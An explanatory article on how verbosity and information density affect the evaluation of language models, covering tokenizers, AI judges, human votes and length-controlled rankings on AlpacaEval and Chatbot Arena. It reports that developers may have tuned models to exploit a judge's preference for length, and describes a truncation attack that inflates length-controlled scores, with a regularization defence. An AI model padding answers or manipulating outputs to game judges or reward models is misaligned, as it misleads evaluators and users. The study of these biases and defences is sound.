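# Measuring information density and verbosity as signals of model quality

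## What length, verbosity and information density mean

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and researchers, developers and buyers compare models by giving each the same request and judging the answers. Human raters and automated graders tend to favour longer answers by more than their content justifies, which researchers call verbosity bias, so a ranking built on their judgments can reward length. One remedy is to correct the ranking for this bias, and another is to measure how much useful information an answer holds for its size. Both require distinguishing length, verbosity and information density, which people often confuse in everyday speech.

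*Length* is the number of characters, words or tokens in a text, where a token is the piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads and writes. *Verbosity* is text beyond what the task needs. *Information density* is useful content per unit of text, however the content is measured. Even a two-sentence reply can be verbose if the question needed only a yes or no, while a ten-page contract may not be. The field uses these terms loosely. For example, Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks models, puts a "Verbosity" rating next to its count of the tokens that a model produced on the firm's tests (110 million, in one entry for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1). That count measures length, since it would be just as high if the tests had needed every token.

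Suppose someone asks how to tell whether a year is a leap year, and gets one of these answers:

| Answer | Text | Words | Characters | Rules stated | Rules per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | It is divisible by 4. | 5 | 21 | 1 | 20 |
| Complete | It is divisible by 4. Years ending in 00 must also be divisible by 400. | 15 | 71 | 2 | 13.3 |
| Padded | Great question! Leap years can be confusing, so let's break it down. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4. However, it is important to note that years ending in 00 must also be divisible by 400. I hope this helps! | 45 | 222 | 2 | 4.4 |

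The terse answer is the densest of the three, but it is the only one that misleads the reader, because 1900 was not a leap year even though it is divisible by 4. The padded answer gives the same two rules as the complete one in three times the words. Ranking by length puts the padded answer first and ranking by density puts the terse one first, so a rater can pick out the complete answer only by knowing what the person asking needed.

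In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) turn that judgment into a reference text called the minimal sufficient answer, the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. They wrote one for each of 304 English prompts, trimmed it until any further cut would have damaged it, and revised or dropped the prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing. The remaining prompts cover a narrow range: unclear messages that call for a short question back, requests for single facts such as the capital of Australia, and requests for one-line computer commands. These have a stable shortest answer, but a request for advice on a career change probably doesn't, because people can disagree about which parts of the advice are needed.

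### Too long and too short

The philosopher H. P. Grice described the norm behind both complaints in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He treated talk as a cooperative activity and listed maxims that speakers normally expect each other to follow. Under his maxim of quantity, a speaker should be as informative as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more. Grice gave the example of someone mending a car who needs four screws and expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

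How much information an answer should include depends on the purpose of the exchange. For a person who only cares about years between 1901 and 2099, the terse answer above is always correct, and the rule about years ending in 00 is unnecessary.

Grice was less sure of the second half, against giving too much information, than of the first. He wrote that excess information might only waste time, though it can also raise side issues or mislead hearers, who may look for a point in it. He also suspected that his maxim of relevance already ruled it out. He put brevity, the avoidance of "unnecessary prolixity", under a different heading, among the maxims about how to say something rather than how much to say.

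The padded answer contains no surplus information, but it uses too many words to give the required information, so its density is lower. Suppose we instead add a true but unrequested sentence to the complete answer: "Pope Gregory XIII introduced this rule in 1582." A reader who counts the new sentence as two statements (who introduced the rule, and when) finds four statements in 23 words, or 17.4 per 100, up from 13.3. A reader who counts it as one finds 13.0 per 100, a slight fall. A density figure can therefore fail to reveal irrelevant material, and whether it rises or falls can depend on how finely the reader divides a sentence into statements.

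### Characters, words and tokens

Measured density also depends on the unit of length. The terse leap-year answer is 1.5 times as dense as the complete one when measured in words, and about 1.7 times as dense when measured in characters. Token counts are less stable than either, because each family of models has its own tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from a large sample of text. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, an algorithm repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent strings end up as single tokens, and rare ones are split into several. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four to nine tokens, depending on the model.

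Two rules of thumb equate a token with four characters or with 0.75 of a word. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) tested both rules by running ten tokenizers over eight kinds of text, with 50 samples of each kind, and found them too simple. For the same kind of text, the number of characters per token differed between tokenizers by roughly 20 to 50 percent, and by 100 percent for emojis and strings of digits. Essays averaged about 25 percent more characters per token than technical papers. The tokenizers of Claude and Gemini averaged well above 0.75 words per token on the 5,000 most frequent English words, while those of DeepSeek and Mistral averaged closer to 0.6 on the top 10,000. For English words picked at random, most of them rare, the average fell to between 0.35 and 0.45.

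Even with the same tokenizer, the number of tokens in a text of a given length varies. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) reports a range from about 2.4 to 5.5 bytes per token between documents (an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte), so a passage of about 4,000 bytes might be about 1,000 tokens in one book and 1,600 in another. The same content can also need up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another, according to earlier research reviewed in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026).

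Tokenizers also change from one version of a model to the next. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. For Claude Sonnet 5, released that June, Anthropic put the increase over Sonnet 4.6 at about 30 percent and told developers not to reuse their old token counts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) measured the change on whole documents in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*. The English text of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights went from 2,356 tokens to 3,341, while the Mandarin text went only from 3,334 to 3,360. Measured in statements per token, the density of the English text fell by about 30 percent, even though the text was the same.

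Comparisons between models therefore need a common unit, which is why Borisov and colleagues count characters. Another option is to count every model's tokens with the same tokenizer. Roberts and colleagues similarly convert the maximum input sizes that developers advertise into the tokens of a single reference model. Neither method makes languages comparable, since Chinese expresses the same content in far fewer characters than English. Cost should still be measured in each provider's own tokens, because providers charge by them.

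### The visible answer and the reasoning behind it

Many current models work through a problem in *reasoning tokens* before writing the *visible answer*, the text that the user sees. They can generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning but bills it as output. In the guide's sample bill, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were used for reasoning. That leaves 162 for everything else, so this answer's density would be about seven times higher if measured over the visible text instead of the total.

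Which count to use depends on the purpose. The visible count affects reading time, and the total determines the cost. The two can move in opposite directions, because a model may reason at length and then reply in one line, and developers can adjust the amount of reasoning with a setting. A short visible answer is therefore poor evidence that the model did little reasoning. A report that one model "uses fewer tokens" than another is hard to interpret unless it specifies which tokens were counted.

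### How raters judge open-ended answers

Unlike a multiple-choice test, a request to explain a contract or plan a journey has no answer key, because many different answers would be acceptable. Evaluators therefore mostly use *pairwise comparison*, in which a rater looks at two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which its answer is picked.

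The rater may be a person or an *AI judge*, a language model that grades or compares the answers of other models. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that was influential in 2023 and 2024, used an AI judge. In the procedure described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the tested model and a fixed baseline model each answered 805 instructions. A version of GPT-4 then compared each pair of answers, shown in random order, and assigned a probability to preferring the tested model's answer. The win rate was the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage, so a model compared with itself would score 50. The win rate depends on the baseline and the instructions, and it doesn't show why the judge preferred one answer, because accuracy, tone and length all affect the same number.

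Chatbot Arena, which the company LMArena now runs, collects the votes of people instead. Users type a request, receive answers from two anonymous models and choose between them. With hundreds of models, many pairs never meet, so the organisers need a way to infer a full ranking from a patchy record of votes. They use the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical method that its namesakes published in 1952 and that also serves to rank sports teams. It gives each competitor one number, its strength, and ties the strengths to the chance of winning:

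P(A beats B) = logistic(strength A − strength B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength A − strength B))

Equal strengths give each side a 50 percent chance of winning, and a lead of one unit gives the stronger side a 73 percent chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change these chances. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

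Leaderboards usually stretch the scale to match chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In the sample ranking that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking software, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1,124 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash has 1,061. The gap of 63 points equals 0.36 on the original scale, and logistic(0.36) is 0.59, so users would prefer Pro's answer about 59 times in 100. Part of that lead could in principle come from longer answers, because a Bradley–Terry strength reflects anything that consistently wins votes.

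The same formula can score single answers. Developers train a *reward model* on such preferences to read a prompt and an answer and output one number, a score that they then use to train other models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, for every pair in the training data, developers subtract the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score and pass the difference through the logistic function. The result is the probability that the reward model assigns to the rater's choice, and training increases it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the score is a proxy learned from comparisons and reflects whatever features of the answers the raters were responding to. If length was one of them, training a language model on this score rewards it for writing more.

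With a *grading rubric*, the evaluator lists in advance what a good answer must contain, and a grader checks each answer against the list instead of comparing it with another answer. The grader in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, sees one criterion at a time and returns true or false with a short reason. *LiveMedBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, also gives each criterion a weight, positive for facts that belong in the answer and negative for errors. The score is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total of the positive weights and clipped to the range 0 to 1.

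If a rubric gives one point for each leap-year rule, the terse answer scores 0.5, and the complete and padded answers both score 1. Such a rubric neither rewards nor penalizes padding. Longer answers also have more chances to meet a criterion, and only negative weights offset this. For example, if the rubric set a weight of −1 on calling 1900 a leap year and the padded answer added that error, its score would drop to 0.5.

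None of these methods reports density. To use it as another signal of quality, researchers would need to know whether they can measure it reliably, since the number of statements depends on who counts them and the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. They would also need to know whether high density indicates a more capable model or only one whose developers trained it to write tersely.

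## How often human raters and AI judges prefer the longer answer

Researchers measure a rater's preference for length in two ways. The first is to check how verdicts in ordinary comparisons vary with the difference in length between the two answers. They may report the share of comparisons that the longer answer won, or a correlation between −1 and +1, which is positive if longer answers tend to win. The second is an experiment in which they add filler to an answer or cut content from it, then see whether the rater prefers the edited version to the original.

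The leap-year answers from the previous section show why the two methods can disagree. A rater has good reason to prefer the complete answer to the misleading terse one, but gains nothing from the extra words by choosing the padded answer over the complete one. Ordinary comparisons count both choices as wins for the longer answer, so the total doesn't show how many there were of each kind. Longer answers may win because they contain more information, come from better models, or have clearer formatting. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) warn in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that a simple correlation can conflate several such features.

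*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, used a rubric to measure quality separately from preference. The preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones, yet models with higher Bradley–Terry scores tended to do worse on the criteria that matter most for safety. The extra text may have had other merits, but it did not make the preferred answers safer.

Adding filler makes an answer longer without adding content, so a rater who prefers the padded version shows verbosity bias. Truncating answers tests whether a rater who rejects filler simply likes short texts. If that rater also prefers the full answer to a truncated copy, the rater is responding to content. The truncation test proves little by itself, because a rater who always chose the longer text would get every pair right.

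Editing an answer to change only its length is difficult, because it is hard to write filler that adds no content. In one pair from Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise: a healthier heart, stronger muscles and less stress. The wordy version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol, so a reader could reasonably prefer it for the detail. A language model that rewrites an answer may also correct typos or change the tone. *RATE* (2024) describes a way to reduce this problem by rewriting the answer, rewriting the result back to the original length, and comparing the two rewrites, so that both include the rewriter's incidental changes. Results from this method suggested that the length bias of reward models might be mainly an artifact of cruder comparisons.

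### What people prefer

Scale AI bases its SEAL Showdown leaderboard on votes from people who use its chat application. The application occasionally shows a user two answers to their latest message, one from the model they have been talking to and one from a rival, without naming the models. The user can pick one answer, or mark both as good or both as bad. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (September 2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20 percent of the time, while an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. The two figures add up to less than 100 percent because users could also declare a tie.

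These figures describe ordinary comparisons, and two answers that differ by 2,000 tokens, or well over a thousand English words, almost certainly differ in content as well as length. They also differ in how long they take to appear, and users tended to prefer answers that loaded more slowly. Scale AI suspects that people associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer, but adds that factors missing from its analysis could explain the correlations.

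To see how much length affected the ranking, Scale AI added the difference in tokens to its Bradley–Terry regression, which the next section explains. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both often write long answers, fell from first place to fourth and from fifth to tenth. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 Chat rose from a tie for second place to a tie for first, because the leaderboard puts one model above another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. Length therefore predicted votes well enough to reorder the top of the table. We can't tell from the votes whether the Gemini models' lower ranks are fairer, because that depends on how much of their extra text was useful.

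Experiments that vary the length of a text for human readers are rarer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports one in which 179 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Different participants saw the same answer with different explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version had no explanation, only a sentence of about nine words stating the model's confidence.

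Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. Yet the extra text did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, they would rate the correct one higher about 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with none, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The three-point difference is too small to suggest that long explanations made their judgments worse.

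The experiment measured confidence, and people may not vote for the answer they trust most. It also used models that are now old, and most participants lacked the expertise to check the harder answers. Still, its results make it plausible that longer answers win votes because readers who can't verify an answer take a longer explanation as a sign that it is correct.

Preferences also vary between groups of users. Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) analysed three public collections of votes in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, keeping only pairs of answers with similar meanings. They scored each answer for "information richness" rather than length. Higher richness raised the odds of winning by 89 percent in one collection and 68 percent in another, but had no significant effect in the third. In a follow-up with ten people, the more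 extraverted participants tended to prefer less rich answers, but the sample is far too small to support conclusions about personality. The differences between the three collections suggest that one leaderboard's voters may not represent another's.

### AI judges on ordinary answers

Concern about verbosity bias in AI judges dates from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues and Saito and colleagues both reported it. Borisov and colleagues summarise the early finding that GPT-4, then the usual judge, tended to favour longer answers over shorter ones of comparable quality. Zheng and colleagues also introduced MT-Bench that year, a set of open-ended questions with human votes on pairs of answers.

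*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI judges: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1. Four models each summarized 200 science articles from the *Guardian* in about a tenth of the original length, and the judges compared every pair of summaries of the same article. Each judge saw each pair in both orders and had to pick a winner each time, for a total of 2,400 verdicts per judge. On the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74 percent of decided pairs, and the winner was on average 13 to 14 words longer than the loser.

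Some of those wins were probably fair, because the models often missed their target length, mostly by writing too little. Half of the first drafts from GLM-4.5-Air, which did worst, had less than 23 percent of the target word count. A summary that short has to leave out facts that a full-length one has room for, so a judge that doesn't favor padding could still have preferred the longer text.

Zarei and colleagues then enforced the target with a procedure called Divide-Verify-Refine. A program counts the words in each draft. If the count is off by more than 10 percent, the program sends the model the count and the target with a prompt to revise. After five failed drafts, the model starts again in a fresh conversation with a lower stated limit, and the loop continues until a draft fits or the model has made 100 attempts. Only 4 of the 800 summaries reached that cap, and those were within 17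 percent of the target. With the target enforced, the winning summary was on average about one word longer than the losing one. The longer summary won about 57 percent of decided pairs (55 to 59 percent, depending on the judge).

The 17-point drop does not measure the bias alone, because the budget changed the summaries' content as well as their length. When a draft was too short, the program prompted the model to add important details, so the short summaries gained both facts and words. Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure guarantees a summary's length but not its content.

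The remaining 57 percent is no easier to interpret. The researchers attribute it more to content than to verbosity, which is plausible when the texts are so close in length. But the budget still allows one summary to be about a fifth longer than another (110 words against 90, for a target of 100), so some bias toward length could remain. In a text this short, a few extra words can also add a fact, or the model that uses its full allowance may be the better summarizer. Swapping the order of the two summaries also reversed the winner in 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and on whether the article came before or after the summaries. Separating these explanations would require adding pure filler to the same summaries and running the judges again.

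*AudioJudge* (2025) comes closer to isolating length without editing any answers. It tests models that listen to and judge spoken answers, using pairs that human raters had called ties and whose transcripts differed in length by at least five tokens. A judge that agreed with the raters and ignored length would pick the longer answer about half the time, but all the judges picked it significantly more often. This bias hardly changed the ranking of the models that gave the answers, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and no particular model benefited. The method assumes that tied answers were equally good, but if people also favour length, the longer answer in a tie may have been slightly worse.

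Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no relation between length and verdict across 21 judges from nine providers, including models new that spring, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Zarei and colleagues had measured an average of 0.25 on their first drafts, and the two studies share two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b. Norman and colleagues conclude that verbosity bias has become much less of a practical concern over the past two generations of models, at least with the single prompt they used.

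There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. First, the group includes judges from the spring of 2024, such as GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B, and they also scored below 0.011, so the data show no change from a biased generation to an unbiased one. The difference from earlier work may instead come from how the bias was measured. Second, a correlation near zero is as ambiguous as a high one. A judge biased toward length can still score close to zero if the longer answers in a collection are worse on average. If the longer answers are better, even an unbiased judge should show some positive correlation, which makes it surprising that 21 such different judges show almost none.

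### AI judges on filler and cuts

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran both kinds of editing test on five judges. For the filler test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, then wrote an expanded version of each answer that was supposed to add no new facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. A judge that assessed only content should call each pair a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer text minus the share in which it preferred the shorter, so it ranges from −1 (always shorter) to +1 (always longer). For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 full answers, which averaged 485 words, to about 40 percent of their length, stopping at the end of a sentence.

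Soumik also varied the judge's instructions. Under the simple prompt, the judge had to give a verdict with reasons. Under a second, it had to write a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. A third added a rubric with five criteria, and the judge saw each pair in both orders, with conflicting verdicts recorded as a tie.

| Judge | Filler score, simple prompt | Filler score, step by step | Filler score, step by step with rubric | Full answers preferred to cut ones, simple prompt |
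|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 22 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 24 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 25 of 25 |

With the simple prompt, three of the five judges preferred the longer text, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter text. In the truncation test, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the full answer almost every time, so they were not just picking the shorter text. Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest preference for filler and also made the most mistakes on the truncated answers, though only three in 25.

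The evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers concision is weak, however. A score of −0.12 on 50 pairs means that the shorter text won six more times than the longer one. Choosing at random would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, almost half the time. Also, in 16 of the 50 pairs, the version that was meant to be longer came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in about a third of the test the "longer" text was the original answer, with no filler added.

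The same study found a stronger preference for formatting. When the same content was presented as plain prose and in Markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold type, the judges favoured the Markdown version by scores of +0.10 to +0.76. Two human annotators chose it only 57 percent of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. Where longer answers also have more headings and lists, researchers studying ordinary comparisons can mistake this preference for a preference for length.

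Other filler tests mostly agree with Soumik's. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and paired each answer with a wordier rewrite. Four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the wordier version 60.1 percent of the time. Some of the rewrites added detail, which could in principle justify that rate. But three people also judged each pair, and length and vagueness were the two features on which the AI judges differed most from the human majority. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests judges that handle both images and text, and reports that wordier answers with the same meaning swayed them even more than the order of the answers did. The effect varied among the judges, some of which strongly favoured the wordier text.

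In all of these tests the two versions were meant to be equally good. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, instead started with pairs in which one answer was verifiably better and had another model pad the worse one, so a judge that preferred the padded answer would be wrong. Their judges were small models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, which can answer immediately or generate reasoning tokens first. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, scored 73.9 out of 100 for consistency on the padded pairs without reasoning and 83.5 with it. On a set of hard chat questions, where the better answer is often only subtly better, its score rose from 59.5 to 71.9 with reasoning.

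Reasoning raised the model's accuracy on ordinary, unpadded pairs by a similar amount, about 10.5 points, so it seems to have made the model a better judge in general rather than one especially resistant to padding. This may also explain why Jayarao and colleagues saw an improvement while Soumik's step-by-step prompts made several judges favour length more. A judge that works through the problem can find an error in one answer however much text surrounds it, but when both answers are equally good, a judge that must analyse them in detail may mistake extra words for thoroughness. No one has tested this explanation directly, and the two studies used very different models.

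### How far the bias depends on the judge and the prompt

The choice of judge matters. With the same 50 pairs and the same simple prompt, Soumik's scores ranged from −0.12 to +0.44 across judges. Chance could explain part of that spread, but it is very unlikely to explain a difference of 28 pairs. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some reward models preferred longer maths answers while others preferred shorter ones.

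The prompt may matter almost as much. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which did not favour length with the simple prompt, moved towards the longer text with both of the more elaborate ones, and all five judges then had positive scores. Soumik's rubric covered accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Padding can make a text look more complete or more deeply reasoned than it is, and none of the criteria directly addresses unnecessary length. But the scores also rose with the step-by-step prompt, which had no rubric, so the criteria can't fully explain the change.

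The result also depends on the answers being compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest preference for filler in Soumik's test, but their correlations on MT-Bench, measured by Norman and colleagues, were 0.003 and 0.001. Both results can be right, because answers in ordinary comparisons usually differ in quality and a judge can base its verdict on that difference. Filler tests remove the difference, so even a mild preference for length can decide the outcome. The bias would then matter most in comparisons between models of similar quality, which also decide the top places on a leaderboard.

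Verbosity bias is common among AI judges, but its size varies between judges and even within one model. In filler tests, most judges preferred the longer text, and the few exceptions disappeared when the prompt changed. The judges in those tests date from 2025 or earlier, except possibly some in *MM-JudgeBias*, and Norman and colleagues' correlations can't show whether newer judges would favour padded text. Anyone relying on a particular judge would therefore need to test it on padded and truncated answers, with the prompt and kind of task they plan to use.

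There is less evidence for human raters than for AI judges. Human votes strongly favour longer answers, and longer explanations raise readers' confidence without improving their judgment, but few researchers have asked people to choose between an answer and a padded copy of it.

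## Removing the effect of length by regression

The organisers of a leaderboard usually have only the models' answers and the raters' verdicts. They can't make the answers equally long afterwards, but they can estimate what the verdicts would have been if the lengths had matched. They use *regression*, a statistical method that fits a formula to past results. The formula predicts the winner of a comparison from several factors, including which models were competing and how much longer one answer was. The organisers then set the length term to zero and recompute the results. AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge, and Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, both adopted this method in 2024.

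### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues kept AlpacaEval's comparisons between a tested model and a fixed baseline, and changed only the calculation that follows them. Their *length-controlled win rate* estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. They predict each verdict with a logistic regression, which (measuring everything relative to the baseline) has this form:

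P(model's answer preferred) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(length gap / s) + ψ × γ)

The first part, θ, is the model term: how much better or worse the model is than the baseline in general.

The second part is the length term. The length gap is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these gaps. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, so each further increase in length counts for less. The coefficient φ sets how strongly length affects the verdict.

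In the third part, the instruction term, γ describes how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ describes how the model's results vary with that difficulty. A baseline that is weak at coding will lose many coding comparisons regardless of response length, and accounting for this makes the other estimates more precise.

Suppose a model has a θ of 0.2 and a φ of 0.8, its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is zero. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. Adding θ gives 0.81, and logistic(0.81) is 0.69, so the model has a 69 percent chance of winning. Without the length term, only 0.2 remains, and the chance falls to 55 percent. Length therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the model's lead over an even chance. Doubling the length gap would have raised the 69 percent only to 73 percent, and no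 gap could have raised it much further.

Dubois and colleagues fit the formula in two stages. They first estimate γ for every instruction from the verdicts on all 120-plus models on the leaderboard. Then they hold those values fixed and estimate θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones. Finally, they drop the length term, predict the model's chance of winning on each instruction, and average the results. The score still behaves like a win rate. For example, swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 55 into 45.

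The correction was tested by asking several models to answer "with as much detail as possible" or as concisely as possible without leaving out necessary information. The table gives win rates in percent against the same baseline, GPT-4 Turbo with neither instruction.

| Model | Raw: detailed | Raw: standard | Raw: concise | Controlled: detailed | Controlled: standard | Controlled: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
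| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |

Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo could beat itself 64 percent of the time just by writing more, and Claude 2.1 could overtake the standard version of GPT-4. The correction removed most of this advantage for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral. It worked less well for Claude 2.1, whose corrected score was still two-thirds higher with the detailed prompt than with the concise one. Some of the remaining advantage may be fair, since a model told to be concise may drop content that the user needed.

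The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This improvement is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). It is also surprising because Arena's voters favour longer answers too, so removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval could have moved the two rankings apart.

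Dubois and colleagues' suggested explanation is that model developers had a reason to exploit the judge's preference for length once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard. AlpacaEval's developers had left that preference uncorrected because human raters showed a similar one when they first compared the two. The correction lowered the ranks of several open models trained on preference data. One version of Mistral, with answers averaging 2,616 characters, fell eight places. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which averaged 1,140 characters, rose twenty. We would expect this pattern if some developers had tuned their models to AlpacaEval's judge, but it doesn't prove that they did.

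The baseline wrote long answers, averaging 2,049 characters, so most of the leading models wrote shorter ones and gained from the correction. GPT-4's score nearly doubled, from 15.8 to 30.2. The correction raises the scores of models with short answers by assuming that longer answers from them would have been just as good.

### Cutting off the losing answers

A developer could exploit the length correction by keeping the answers that clearly beat the baseline at about the same length and cutting all the others down to a few characters. The full-length answers would win and the fragments would lose, so shortness would predict losing almost perfectly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict that the model would win nearly every comparison if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

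Dubois and colleagues tried this attack on answers from GPT-4. The edited answers had a raw win rate of 3.7 percent but a length-controlled rate of 25.9 percent. As a defence, they added *regularization*, a penalty on large values of φ during fitting, so that the regression attributes results to the model term as far as possible and only the remainder to length. This reduced the length-controlled rate of the edited answers to 12.2 percent and had almost no effect on models whose answers had not been manipulated.

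The score was still more than three times the raw rate. But the GPT-4 versions near the top of the leaderboard had controlled scores of 30 percent or more with their answers intact, so a developer would have gained nothing from this attack, even without the defence. The attack matters more as a warning that the regression can't separate losses caused by short answers from losses caused by bad ones.

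### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, applied the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) opens with the question of why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. The proposed answer was *style control*, which adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry regression:

P(A beats B) = logistic(strength A − strength B + c₁ × length + c₂ × lists + c₃ × headings + c₄ × bold)

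Each of the four style features compares the two answers. For length, it is the difference in tokens divided by the sum:

(tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20 tokens out of a combined 1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20 out of 60, or 0.33. The second pair counts as about 17 times as different, which matches how a reader would see them. LMSYS then normalized the features so that their coefficients could be compared. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the feature coefficients together, and the leaderboard ranks models by strength alone.

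The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If the normalized features are measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer gains about 43 points on the leaderboard's chess-style scale. That would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 56 percent. The same increase in lists adds about 5 points.

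When LMSYS left length out and controlled only for formatting, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them. By contrast, formatting influenced Soumik's AI judges more than filler did. The two results are hard to compare because Soumik edited texts, while LMSYS analysed ordinary votes.

Although length had the strongest effect on votes, it didn't always have the strongest effect on ranks:

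| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting control than from the length control. Controlling for a feature changes a model's rank only if the model differs from its rivals on that feature, and where many models have similar scores, a few points can move a model several places. The changes were similar on the harder prompts, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second place to a tie for first and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

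AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model, while Arena uses one coefficient for all of them. Arena's version is harder for a single developer to manipulate, but it assumes voters respond to extra length the same way whichever model wrote it.

### How Arena uses style control now

LMSYS first published the controlled ranking alongside the ordinary one. Style control later became the default, probably before July 2025. In May 2025, when the project relaunched as a company, LMArena described style control as one of the site's features but did not call it the default. The company, now called Arena, has logged its changes in method since July 2025 in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The changelog has no entry for the switch, but an entry from August 26, 2025 describes an exception to the default.

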